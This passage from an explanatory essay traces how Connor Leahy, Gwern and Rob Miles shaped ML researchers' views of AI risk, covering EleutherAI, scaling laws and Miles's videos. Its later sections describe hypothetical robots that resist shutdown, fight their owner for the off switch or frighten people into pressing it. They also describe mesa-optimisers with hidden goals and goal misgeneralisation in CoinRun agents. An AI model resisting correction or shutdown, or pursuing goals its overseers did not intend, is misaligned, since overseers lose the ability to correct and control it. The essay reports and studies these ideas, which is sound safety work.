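Leahy worked on only part of what EleutherAI built, according to its contributor lists. It is easy to credit him with all of it because interviewers and event organisers often introduce him as the group's founder.

| Work | First-named contributors | Leahy's place |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Leo Gao, Stella Biderman, Sid Black | last of 12 |
| GPT-Neo | Sid Black, Leo Gao, Phil Wang | fourth of 5 |
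| GPT-J | Ben Wang, Aran Komatsuzaki | not listed |
| Evaluation Harness | Leo Gao, Jonathan Tow, Stella Biderman | not listed |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Sid Black, Stella Biderman, Eric Hallahan | eighth of 17 |
| Pythia | Stella Biderman, Hailey Schoelkopf, Quentin Anthony | not listed |

In machine learning, a paper's first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it. Leahy is listed last on the Pile paper, which could mean that he led the project, but a group of volunteers without bosses may not have followed the custom. On the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, he is in the alphabetical part of the author list, so his position there doesn't indicate his role.

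The lists also leave out work that Leahy clearly did. He brought the chips, helped found the group, led it in its early years and evidently spent some nights debugging TensorFlow. But Black did more of the work on GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX-20B, Gao on the Pile and the Evaluation Harness, Wang on GPT-J, and Biderman on Pythia. If researchers listened to Leahy because of EleutherAI's models, it was partly because of the skill of people who didn't necessarily share his views.

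Leahy was still an undergraduate in 2019, but by July 2021 at least one AI company valued his own skills enough to employ him. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038*, from that month, introduces him as a machine learning researcher with a day job at Aleph Alpha, a German company that builds language models.

### Whether the group drew its members to alignment

EleutherAI offers a rough test of whether respect earned by building models carried over to views on AI risk, because people came to build language models and found themselves among people who talked about extinction. One visitor called the server "an unexpectedly terrifying place" where members would discuss with equal cheer a good benchmark result and how AI would take the Earth apart.

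Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer, joined EleutherAI because he was annoyed at not having access to GPT-3. He wrote in the group's history that its focus on alignment led him to take up AI safety "for the first time in my life", and he came to see the dangers of superhuman intelligence as real. He learned about those dangers from the people building the models, as we would expect if the standing they earned by building carried over to their views on risk.

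But ten people wrote reflections for that history, and only Purohit describes such a change. Gao, a co-founder, mentions alignment among the topics people discussed. The other eight write about the friendships, the jokes, the pace of the work, and how much they had learned. Horace He thought that the people who stayed had "nothing in common but an interest in pushing AI research forward", which suggests that they were not united by a concern about risk. These were short pieces for a birthday post and nobody had asked about risk, so some of the eight may have changed their minds without mentioning it, but Purohit's account alone shows only that such a change was possible.

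Others at EleutherAI shared Leahy's concern about alignment. Gao compared AI development to a Manhattan Project run by nobodies, with setting fire to the atmosphere as the default outcome. By 2022 the group had an alignment reading group for beginners. Phang and colleagues contrast EleutherAI with BigScience and LAION, two other open projects where they saw little or no interest in existential risk. The contrast suggests that building open models doesn't make people worry about extinction. EleutherAI's members worried more, probably because its founders did and kept raising the subject among people who respected their work.

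The group produced alignment research more slowly than it built models. After its first year, it had published one post on the Alignment Forum, about what scaling implied for alignment. In 2022 its contributions to technical alignment were still mostly blog posts, and its interpretability work was unpublished.

### The argument over releasing the models

People asked EleutherAI why it was spreading a technology that some of its founders thought might lead to catastrophe. It answered in a 2021 post, *Why Release A Large Language Model?*, which argues that the benefits of release outweigh the risks.

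The main benefit was access to model weights, which much interpretability research requires and which were private for GPT-3. Small models are an imperfect substitute because some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the input, become noticeable only in large ones. EleutherAI also took seriously the possibility that the first AI to transform the world would be a scaled-up model of the same general design as GPT-3. If so, researchers could study weaker models of that design while they were still harmless. GPT-3 had been around for a year without taking over the world, so another model of that size presumably wouldn't do so either. The group added that it would not release a model with, say, a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

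The obvious objection to releasing models openly is that it also speeds up AI capabilities. Weights and code that help safety researchers also help the much larger number of people who want to build more powerful systems. Every new competitor also gives the leading companies a reason to hurry, which leaves less time for the research EleutherAI wanted to make possible.

EleutherAI replied that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper. The paper showed that a fairly simple design keeps improving as it grows, so anyone with enough money knew what to do next. OpenAI had estimated its lead over imitators to be about six months at best, and Microsoft, Google, Huawei and others had already built large models. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1 percent of actors to do nearly all the harm, and thought keeping the technology from them was hopeless.

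The 99 percent is a guess. The reply is strong for GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were far smaller than models that companies already had. It is weaker for the Pile, because Meta used parts of it to train models that were larger or better than EleutherAI's own. Meta could easily have collected its own text, so the Pile probably saved it only some time, but the objection is about saved time. EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers with donated chips could build a model like GPT-3, almost anyone could. The volunteers never built one that size, and the donation of chips was very large.

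EleutherAI responded to concerns about misuse by comparing language models to Photoshop. It argued that people had learned to live with doctored photographs without banning the program, and would have to do the same with doctored text. In the meantime, it said, companies that kept their models behind a paid service could claim credit for safety while giving up little, and cheap troll farms went on as before.

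None of this really answers what Shlegeris told Leahy in 2019. Shlegeris had granted that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but argued that AI researchers needed to get used to waiting when someone had safety concerns. EleutherAI's case is almost entirely about direct harm. The group could fairly have replied that OpenAI's caution now coincided with its business interests, since it was selling access to GPT-3, and that Leahy had only promised to respect caution. The pledge about a quadrillion parameters is also a norm of a sort, but it required no restraint because it applied only to a model the group had no prospect of building.

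### Conjecture

In March 2022 Leahy moved from open to closed work when he founded Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company in London, with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. Most of its early staff had belonged to EleutherAI. Clearer Thinking, a podcast that later interviewed him, attributes the move to his concern that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly while the ability to control them lagged far behind.

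Conjecture's staff are better evidence than download counts that Leahy had earned a hearing. Black and the others had worked with him and knew his strengths and limits, and they took jobs at a company that existed because of the risk he warned about. However, the members who followed him probably agreed with him already. One of the company's investors was Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had led AI at Tesla. Leading deep learning researchers rarely invest in alignment companies, but investors may back a talented team without sharing its fears, and several of the others were technology investors with no research background.

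Outsiders could also see less of Conjecture's work than of EleutherAI's. EleutherAI worked in public by default, and Phang and colleagues admit that it could think carefully about which models to release but couldn't vet everything its members said. Conjecture classified its projects as secret, private or public and limited who could know about the first two kinds, so that its research wouldn't help others build more powerful AI. MIRI had made much the same choice in 2018, and secrecy had the same drawback for Conjecture.

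Conjecture came to focus on what it called cognitive emulation, or CoEm, which meant building systems that solve problems through steps a person could follow, so that their makers know the systems' limits. Like MIRI in its search for an alternative to gradient descent, Conjecture was trying to replace the kind of AI that companies were building with one that people understand. Other researchers could not download and use CoEm as they could the Pile.

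In June 2023 an anonymous group called Omega published a long critique of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum. Omega judged the company's research weak and thought it had hired too fast for its results. It also questioned Leahy's trustworthiness, partly because he had overstated what he achieved in 2019 and had changed his position on releasing models. He did overstate his results in his original announcement, but he published the embarrassing scores himself a week later, which is better than most people would have done. He also changed his position on releasing models, but someone who becomes more worried about AI should be expected to become more careful about releasing it. Omega's criticism of the research is harder to judge because so much of that research was private.

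The GPT-2 copy first won Leahy attention, but four years later critics were using it against him. Errors in technical work stay visible, just as successes do. The critics doubted him even though they belonged to the community that shared his concern about AI risk.

### From building to campaigning

Leahy turned to politics while still running Conjecture. In March 2023 he signed the open letter that asked all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That November he spoke at the first AI Safety Summit, held by the British government, after complaining that it would probably achieve little. He also campaigned with ControlAI for governments to pause development of artificial general intelligence. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised.

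Some of Leahy's arguments in this period were his own, and others were familiar. *Episode 3* of the podcast by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, opens with him describing a robot that he sends to fetch coffee. It runs through the wall, throws his grandmother aside, and fights him when he reaches for the off switch, because it can't bring coffee if it is off. MIRI had been making the same point for years. Leahy's work on open models had probably got him invited, but he could have made this argument without having trained one.

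Leahy drew more on his experience with language models when he criticised reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. He compared the result to a smiley-face mask on something alien, which stays on until an unexpected prompt knocks it off. Researchers could test this claim by looking for such prompts, and users found plenty of them when Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in early 2023. At EleutherAI, meanwhile, some of his former colleagues had set up a lab called CarperAI to work on the same method. They may have agreed with him about its weaknesses and wanted to improve it, but they evidently thought it was worth working on.

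In May 2023 Leahy and hundreds of others, many of them AI researchers, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too. By then ML researchers could hear the warning from far more eminent people in the field, so it's hard to credit Leahy with persuading many of the other signatories.

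ControlAI addresses a different audience, lawmakers. It says its American branch, which Leahy now directs, has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, though he was still at Conjecture for part of that time. It has also helped citizens send their representatives over 195,000 messages. ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI, and it doesn't support measures that leave the risk of extinction in place, such as moratoriums on data centres. To show that the risk is real, it cites Nobel laureates, leading AI experts and the heads of AI companies rather than anything Leahy built.

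ControlAI's profile of Leahy cites his record, crediting EleutherAI with building "the first open-source LLMs". That is an exaggeration, because OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 in 2019. A machine learning researcher would probably notice this, but a legislator probably wouldn't. Legislators also have no easy way to judge Leahy's technical work, so for them his years of building models serve as a credential, much as a degree would.

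Leahy's former colleagues continued the work at EleutherAI, which now has 15 staff. It still publishes models and data, and still objects to leaving decisions about AI to a handful of companies. It also develops safeguards that stay in place when someone retrains an open model, and studies deception by AI systems. Its concern with safety has continued since Leahy left, although Gao and others had shared that concern from the start. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't necessarily stop any of EleutherAI's work, and its current description of itself doesn't suggest that it supports or opposes one.

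It is hard to say whether ML researchers stopped listening to Leahy or he mostly stopped talking to them. OpenAI's staff, Zellers, Aleph Alpha and the colleagues who joined Conjecture all took him seriously while he was training models or soon after. There is much less evidence that researchers sought him out as a campaigner, but campaigners also have less reason to approach researchers.

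## What did Gwern's essays on scaling get right, and who took notice?

When Leahy and his friends set out to copy GPT-3 in July 2020, few people outside OpenAI had a worked-out theory of why such models might matter, but Gwern did. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern (2020) argued that GPT-3 was strong evidence for an old and unpopular idea, that neural networks become intelligent mainly by getting larger. He has kept editing the page, and some passages are dated October or December 2020, so not all of it is a forecast from the weeks after GPT-3 appeared.

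### Why guessing the next letter might require understanding

Gwern's main argument is about what a network has to learn in order to predict text well. He measures its error in bits per character. If the network gives the right character a probability of 50 percent, the error is one bit. His figures are only illustrative and come from watching small networks that write one character at a time.

| What the model has learned | Error, bits per character |
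|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | about 5 |
| Words and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words appear together | just under 3 |
| Sentences that make sense | about 2 |
| Passages that sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| As much as a human reader | about 0.7 |

A language model's early gains in prediction are large and take no intelligence, while later gains are tiny and take much more. Gwern gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Any reader notices the mistake, but a model that always got such pronouns right would score less than 0.02 bits per character better than one that guessed. The gain from not calling someone alive and then, ten sentences later, dead is even smaller. A model that has already mastered spelling and grammar can therefore improve only by keeping track of facts like who is alive and what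 a freezer does to ice cream. Gwern concludes that a model that predicted every text as well as a person does would have to understand those texts.

A network could also memorise its training text, and Gwern thinks it will if that works. But there are about eight billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, and no network can store every sum it might be given. A general method of addition is harder to find but covers them all. He suggests that a large network holds many partial solutions at once, and that the memorised ones do best early in training but the general ones overtake them if there is enough varied data. He presents this account of training as speculation.

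For years Gwern found this argument "logically impeccable" but unconvincing. It reminded him of theoretical algorithms that can solve every problem but need a computer larger than the universe. (MIRI's logical induction had much the same weakness.) Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or the network might keep absorbing trivia forever. Finding out required training a very large model.

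### GPT-3 as a test

GPT-3 was a good test of scaling because it differed from GPT-2 mainly in size. Gwern told Patel that if scaling was bogus, the GPT-3 paper should have been unimpressive. He had not been sure how it would turn out, and suspected that the gains were already tailing off and that models much above 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify. Instead, the error kept falling as OpenAI had forecast from smaller models. He was also impressed that GPT-3 could learn from a few examples, because nobody had designed it to do so.

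Gwern saw people on Twitter saying that GPT-3 showed how badly scaling worked, since it didn't even beat the best specialised systems. Others objected to the cost, which he put at about $5 million. He replied that one model could now do the work of hundreds of specialised ones, and that it is easier to make something efficient once it exists.

He told Patel that people had missed this for two reasons. Many had overlooked earlier results, including a 2017 paper from the Chinese company Baidu that found errors falling predictably with scale. Research papers also make discoveries look like feats of insight, when a lot of the work was trial and error on expensive hardware. Even researchers who know their own results came from trial and error may assume that other labs reached theirs by reasoning.

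Gwern's account of the reception is one-sided, though. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern (2022) sums up the early consensus with the title "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". That was a LessWrong post by nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer, so it is weak evidence of opinion in universities. Gwern also notes that the GPT-3 paper won a best paper award about half a year after it appeared, so the researchers who chose the winners evidently took it seriously, even if many others may have scoffed.

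Gwern went on to say that AI researchers have no coherent model of how their field progresses, and that what they say about AI risk is therefore "meaningless". Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a survey that counts against this, because experts were willing to give dates when asked. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked leading AI scientists when AI would fold laundry or write high school essays, and whether it would kill all humans. She received 352 responses.

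In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. They expected the best model to score about 13 percent by June 2022, and Steinhardt's own guess was lower. The actual score was 50 percent.

Gwern wanted forecasts of which abilities would appear at which model size. In December 2020 he complained that almost no researcher would commit to any. He couldn't either, and answered "I don't know" when he asked himself what a model with a much lower error than GPT-3 would be able to do.

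### The scaling law and its correction

What OpenAI could predict was the error. It fitted this formula to GPT-3 and its smaller versions:

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

$L$ is the average error per token, in the natural-logarithm units that OpenAI uses. $C$ is the amount of computation used for training, in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second.

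If we round the exponent to −0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, an 11 percent reduction. A thousand times the compute multiplies it by 0.71, a 29 percent reduction. Each further 11 percent reduction therefore takes ten times as much compute.

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, for which the formula gives an error of 1.73. Gwern calculated that a successor with a thousand times as much compute would reach about 1.24. He also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's error from 3.3, but he seems to have mixed up his units. The 3.3 is in bits, which is about 2.3 in natural-logarithm units, so the error fell by more like a quarter (and the two models weren't scored on the same text). The mistake made his point look weaker than it was, because a thousandfold increase in compute over GPT-3 should reduce the error by a slightly larger proportion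 than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

Based on its formulas, OpenAI had recommended using most of any extra compute to add parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected this advice in 2022, finding that parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens for every parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens per parameter, and the compute used to train it could have produced a better model with about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. DeepMind's demonstration model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and beat a model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute.

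DeepMind's formula for the error also has a floor:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. However large both become, the error never falls below 1.69, because some of what people write next is unpredictable. This floor depends on the text, so it can't be compared directly with Gwern's 1.24. But OpenAI's formula has no floor, which makes distant extrapolations from it unreliable. Gwern made one in a footnote, though he called it irresponsible. He guessed that human readers have about half of GPT-3's error and calculated that matching them would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or around $10 trillion at 2020 prices.

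The Chinchilla paper changed the recommended balance between model size and training data, but left the scaling hypothesis mostly intact. If anything, it strengthened the hypothesis, because it meant that GPT-3 had achieved its results after training on far too little data for its size.

By 2026 the simplest version of the hypothesis looked too simple, because companies no longer relied only on training bigger networks to predict more text. In a note added to the interview, Gwern says that labs have since begun serious reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the early believers whom Gwern credits, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects a new age of research from 2026. This is evidence that size is not enough by itself,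 but much weaker evidence against the importance of computing power, because reinforcement learning uses a great deal of it and works best on a model that has already learned from a lot of text.

Critics had said all along that scale would not be enough. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, granted that there had been "obvious and immense progress" since his well-known attack of 2022, but replied that he had been writing about obstacles to general intelligence, which progress of that kind didn't remove. In 2020 Gwern had fairly challenged sceptics to name the task or the number that would change their minds, though he didn't name one that would change his own.

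### Grading the forecasts

The 2020 essay has few checkable forecasts, but the 2022 follow-up has many, mostly for the following two years. Gwern later judged some of them himself. The grades below take his verdicts into account but don't always match them.

| Forecast | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: models keep improving well beyond GPT-3's size | They did, though leading companies stopped publishing the details | Right |
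| 2020: GPT-3 is unlikely to set off an arms race | By May 2022 several organisations had built their own versions | Wrong |
| 2022: big companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access | OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and its rivals followed | Wrong |
| 2022: video generation comes next, probably without public weights | OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024, but Stability AI had already published a video model's weights | Half right |
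| 2022: someone will get around to generating music | Suno and Udio did | Right |
| 2022: no ordinary "dense" model will have more parameters than Google's PaLM, with 540 billion | No larger one is publicly known | Probably right |
| 2022: the largest image models will resist deliberately misleading pictures without special defences | Nobody has shown this, and researchers mostly moved on | Unproven |
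| 2022: no major progress in self-driving cars | By May 2024 Waymo was driving paying passengers in three cities with nobody at the wheel | Wrong, or at best arguable |
| 2022: automated theorem proving may be about to take off | DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 | Right, two months late |

Gwern was better at forecasting neural networks than companies. In 2020 he thought Google and DeepMind lacked the conviction to follow OpenAI, and he expected DeepMind to keep trying to build a brain piece by piece for another decade or two. Within two years both had large models, which he was listing. He made a similar mistake about ChatGPT, which he calls his most important wrong prediction.

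Gwern's excuse for the ChatGPT mistake is that nobody, including OpenAI, could have known how popular it would be. That seems true. But he had also predicted at least one surprise, and he counts ChatGPT as that surprise. He can't really count the same event as both an unavoidable miss and a correct prediction.

He was also generous to himself about "mixture of experts" models, in which a small router sends each token to a few parts of the network. In 2022 he doubted that this was the right approach, and he later concluded that it wasn't, because newer versions differ a lot from the old ones, with many more and smaller experts. But the newer versions still use routers and have become common, so a stricter judge would probably have given him half credit.

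Gwern's record of predictions is good but not extraordinary. Better coding assistants, for example, were fairly easy to foresee by 2022. His most valuable prediction was the general one he made in 2020, that spending 100 or 1,000 times as much on the same kind of model would be worth it.

### Datasets and experiments

Gwern's essays probably carried more weight with researchers because he also built datasets for training neural networks. He packaged images and labels from Danbooru, a website where volunteers label anime illustrations in great detail, so that anyone could train a network on them. The 2021 edition had about 4.9 million images with 162 million labels. Other researchers used these collections. One group took nearly half a million faces from the 2018 edition to build DAF:re, a benchmark for recognising anime characters. Researchers in this small area of computer vision needed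 labelled drawings, and Gwern provided them for free.

He had also trained GPT-2 to write poetry, and when GPT-3 came out he tested it at length on poems, jokes and other writing. He learned things from this that the benchmark scores did not show. The GPT-3 paper reported poor results on sums with large numbers. Gwern pointed out that the model doesn't receive numbers as single digits, because the software that prepares its text splits them into uneven chunks. Writing the numbers with commas made it markedly better at adding five-digit ones. Meta later split numbers into single digits for its first LLaMA models, which avoids the problem, though there is no sign that Meta got the idea from him.

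He drew the general rule from such cases that a good answer shows that a model contains the relevant knowledge, but a bad answer doesn't show that the knowledge is missing, because the question may have been badly put. This was practical advice for anyone testing language models in 2020, and he could give it because he had spent so long using them.

Much of his other work is closer to librarianship, and researchers can find it useful without caring about his opinions. He started a Reddit forum for papers about scaling, and his *'AI scaling' directory* lists hundreds of them, many with notes in their titles on what he thought mattered.

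### Whose idea was it?

Interviewers have given Gwern more credit than he gives himself. Patel (2024), in *Gwern*, calls him "one of the first people to see LLM scaling coming". That is defensible if it means people outside the AI companies. OpenAI staff had published scaling laws for language models in January 2020 and were already building GPT-3 because they believed in them. Gwern wrote his essay after GPT-3 came out.

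The basic idea is much older. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1998 that AI had been held back by a lack of cheap hardware, and that affordable computers would rival the human brain sometime in the 2020s. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, updated such estimates on his blog. *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis*, an essay on a personal website, quotes his forecast from the end of 2011 of "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. GPT-2 appeared within that period, in 2019, but had only the language ability. That same year Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published "The Bitter Lesson", which argued that methods that make use of more computation keep beating methods that build in human knowledge.

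Gwern himself names Moravec, Legg, Sutskever and Dario Amodei among the few who foresaw the success of scaling, and he says of his own early doubts, "I was wrong and they were right." In 2026 he and others compiled a list of 30 questions for Moravec. Any dispute over credit is therefore mostly with people who introduce Gwern as a prophet.

Gwern's own contribution was to bring together evidence scattered over dozens of papers about games, images, robots and text. He explained why the papers supported the same conclusion and what would follow if they did. The view was still unfashionable, so arguing for it publicly took some nerve, though less than spending millions of dollars on it, as OpenAI had.

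### Signs that researchers noticed

Patel also says that Gwern has "deeply influenced the people building AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but he names none of them. His introduction is weak evidence of that influence, since podcast hosts want their guests to sound important.

There are firmer signs that people in the field noticed Gwern. EleutherAI's members knew who he was when he turned up on their server. In 2021 Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell cited his GPT-3 experiments in a paper on how to write prompts, though both also worked on EleutherAI's models and so belonged to the same circle of outsiders. In 2025 he visited Berkeley AI Research (BAIR), the university's large AI group, and the *‘AI scaling’ directory* lists an account of the visit that he wrote with a co-author named Liu. The visit suggests that someone there thought he was worth talking to, even though he was a freelance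 writer.

By 2025, however, ChatGPT had made scaling respectable, and Gwern had become well known through Patel's podcast. His visit shows that at least some academics eventually listened to him, but not that his essay persuaded them in 2020, when it would have mattered more. It is also hard to show that he influenced the big companies. Google and DeepMind turned to scaling after he had urged it, but they had also watched a competitor succeed with it, which gave them a much stronger reason than a blog post could.

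The interview seems to have changed his circumstances more than anything before it. Readers and viewers gave him a six-figure sum over the following years, and in May 2025 he began spending much more time in the San Francisco Bay Area. Some of the donors may well work on AI, but we can't tell from their gifts what they admired him for.

### Scaling without the worry

Gwern took an interest in AI risk long before he believed in scaling, and someone can accept scaling without being alarmed by it. Scaling is a claim about how people could build very capable AI, and perhaps about how soon. Expecting catastrophe also requires reasons to think that such systems would pursue goals of their own and that people couldn't correct them.

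Most of the 2020 essay doesn't supply those reasons. To an executive, it is largely an argument for spending more, and a reader could conclude that the main danger was being late. Gwern scolds Google and DeepMind for lacking "the courage of their convictions" and praises OpenAI for betting the company. He told Patel that if he had worked at a big AI company, he would have taken satisfaction in making it happen.

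Only an appendix about agency bears on risk. Gwern argues there that a model that predicts human text well has to learn to imitate planning, because people who plan and pursue goals wrote that text. With the right prompt and some way to act, the imitation has real effects, so a model that only predicts text need not stay the harmless tool some people hoped for. His example is SayCan, a Google system in which a language model worked out the steps for a robot to fetch a can of Coke. He doubts that removing human text from the training data would make a model safe, because a network may still learn the useful shortcut of treating a system as if it wanted something. For example, it is easier to predict a river by supposing that it is looking for the lowest path than by following every drop.

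Janus, a sympathetic reader and another pseudonymous writer about language models, disagreed. Janus thought that calling GPT an agent that only cares about playing roles was like calling physics an agent that only cares about obeying its own laws. Gwern embraced the comparison, but his reply doesn't settle the practical question of whether a model that can play a schemer will ever scheme unprompted. In 2024 he told Patel that any agency current systems had was an accidental by-product of their training data. That has since become less true, because companies now deliberately use reinforcement learning to train models to complete long tasks.

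There is no good evidence that people who accepted Gwern's case for scaling went on to accept his view of the risk. Legg, Sutskever and Amodei take both seriously, but they believed in scaling before he did, so he can hardly have led them from one to the other. Many people at EleutherAI also held both views, but Leahy and Gao talked about extinction constantly there, which would explain this at least as well as anything Gwern wrote. His clearest message was that bigger models would work, and both people who feared this and people who wanted to sell the models had reason to pay attention.

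## What did Rob Miles's videos do for ML researchers?

Miles's videos explain why a capable AI might pursue goals its makers never intended, a question that most of Gwern's essay doesn't address. Most of the arguments come from other people. Miles came to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing, and many of his videos explain ideas from MIRI or from other people's papers. If ML researchers had accepted an argument from Miles after dismissing the same argument from Yudkowsky, we would know that the messenger mattered. But hardly anyone seems to have recorded what established researchers thought of the videos, and most of the evidence is about people who weren't researchers yet.

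### From Computerphile to his own channel

In a May 2014 comment on one of Yudkowsky's Facebook posts, Miles suggested the word "corrigible" for an AI that lets people correct it. MIRI titled a paper "Corrigibility" the next year, and the term has stayed in use.

Computer scientists explain their subject on Computerphile, so the channel gave Miles a technical audience he hadn't had to build. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for reducing long-term risks, says in *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 Grants* (2020) that his Computerphile videos often got more than 100,000 views when his own channel averaged about 20,000. By 2020, videos on his own channel usually passed 100,000 too.

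The fund gave him $60,000 that year, and viewers supported him through the donation site Patreon, so he didn't have to upload often, even though YouTube favors frequent uploads. In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), he admits that he runs the channel "pretty poorly". He wants each video to be the best one on its subject, so he works slowly and often throws out half-finished ones.

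### The stop button

In the March video *AI "stop button" problem*, Miles (2017) asked how to put an off switch on a general AI. In his example, a robot told to make tea is about to crush a baby in its path because its only goal is to make tea, and its owner reaches for the button.

A small calculation shows why the button may not help. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for making tea and has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, so carrying on is worth 9 points on average. It always picks the option worth the most points on average. Its designers can choose how many points it gets for shutting down.

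| Points for shutting down | The robot's best option |
|---|---|
| 0 | Keep people away from the button and make the tea |
| 10 | Press the button itself, immediately |
| 10, but only if a person presses it | Get someone to press it, for example by frightening them |
| 9 | Either one, since both are worth the same |

Setting the reward at exactly 9 works only while carrying on to make the tea is also worth 9. If the robot finds that the kettle has already boiled, its chance of making tea might rise to 95 percent. Carrying on is then worth 9.5 points, so the robot resists being shut down. If the milk has run out, carrying on is worth less than 9, and the robot would rather shut down. The designers could continuously adjust the reward to match, but a robot that is indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working.

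Viewers responded by trying to fix the robot. In *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem*, a thread on the forum of the blog Boing Boing, one suggested adding a second AI on top of the first to control it. Another thought long-term thinking would solve the problem. A third was disappointed and said that real designers would never do anything so simple. Someone replied that tea obviously stands for a much more complex goal, and that changing the numbers doesn't remove the problem. These hobbyists were able to argue about the mechanism without knowing anything about Miles or MIRI.

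Miles returned to the subject that August in Computerphile's *Stop Button Solution?* (2017), which presents a promising idea called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from what they do. In the cooperative version, the robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without being sure what they are, so when the person reaches for the stop button, the robot learns that it is probably doing something wrong.

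Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its owner would value its plan at 10 points, and a 10 percent chance that the plan is a disaster worth −50. If it prevents its owner from interfering, it can expect

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$$

points. If it leaves the button alone and its owner presses it only when the plan is a disaster, it can expect

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9.$$

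So the robot leaves the button alone, but this depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner presses the button at random half the time, leaving it alone is worth only 2 points, and the robot does better by ignoring its owner. The University of Cambridge's talk announcement, *'Off-Switch Games' and Corrigibility*, notes that researchers disagree about whether the method can guarantee corrigibility in every case.

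Miles told Byford that methods for inferring goals work best on rational agents, which is a difficulty because people make mistakes. For example, a machine that observes a cyclist falling off his bike has to infer whether he meant to fall.

The stop-button video makes much the same point about off switches as MIRI did, but a programmer can check each step of its argument in his head. The video doesn't show that anyone will build a machine that pursues a fixed score so single-mindedly. To be convinced of that, a sceptical ML researcher would want to see what trained systems do.

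### A coin at the wrong end of the level

In early 2021 Miles made videos about *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may produce a "mesa-optimiser", a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. They add that this goal may differ from the one its developers trained it for. Because training rewards behaviour, if two goals lead to the same behaviour during training, the reward favours neither, and the developers may find out which one the model learned only after they start using it.

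A few months later, some researchers tested part of this on small neural networks that play video games. Miles reported their results in the video "We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment". Their paper was first titled *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and later *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021).

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, apparently because it had learned to go right.

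In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. An agent that got confused and fell into a pit would also score badly, but it would be less worrying, because incompetence limits the damage it can do.

Three further experiments produced similar results.

- In a maze, the agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, it went to the corner anyway.
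- In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time.
- In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only chests earned points. It had trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful instead, it went out of its way to collect them all, though half were useless.

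The obvious remedy is more varied training, and it works well here. When just 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent became much better at going for the coin. But the developers have to know which variation is missing, and listing everything that might change between a laboratory and the world is much harder than thinking of moving a coin.

Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the CoinRun agent's small network had learned different wrong goals. The "critic", which estimates how many points are coming, gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The "actor", which chooses moves, kept going right when the researchers let the agent walk through that wall, all 114 times it got that far.

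To define when a system has a wrong goal rather than no goal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path $\tau$. One treats it as an agent pursuing some reward, and the other as a device following arbitrary rules. Misgeneralisation means that the score is low and yet

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

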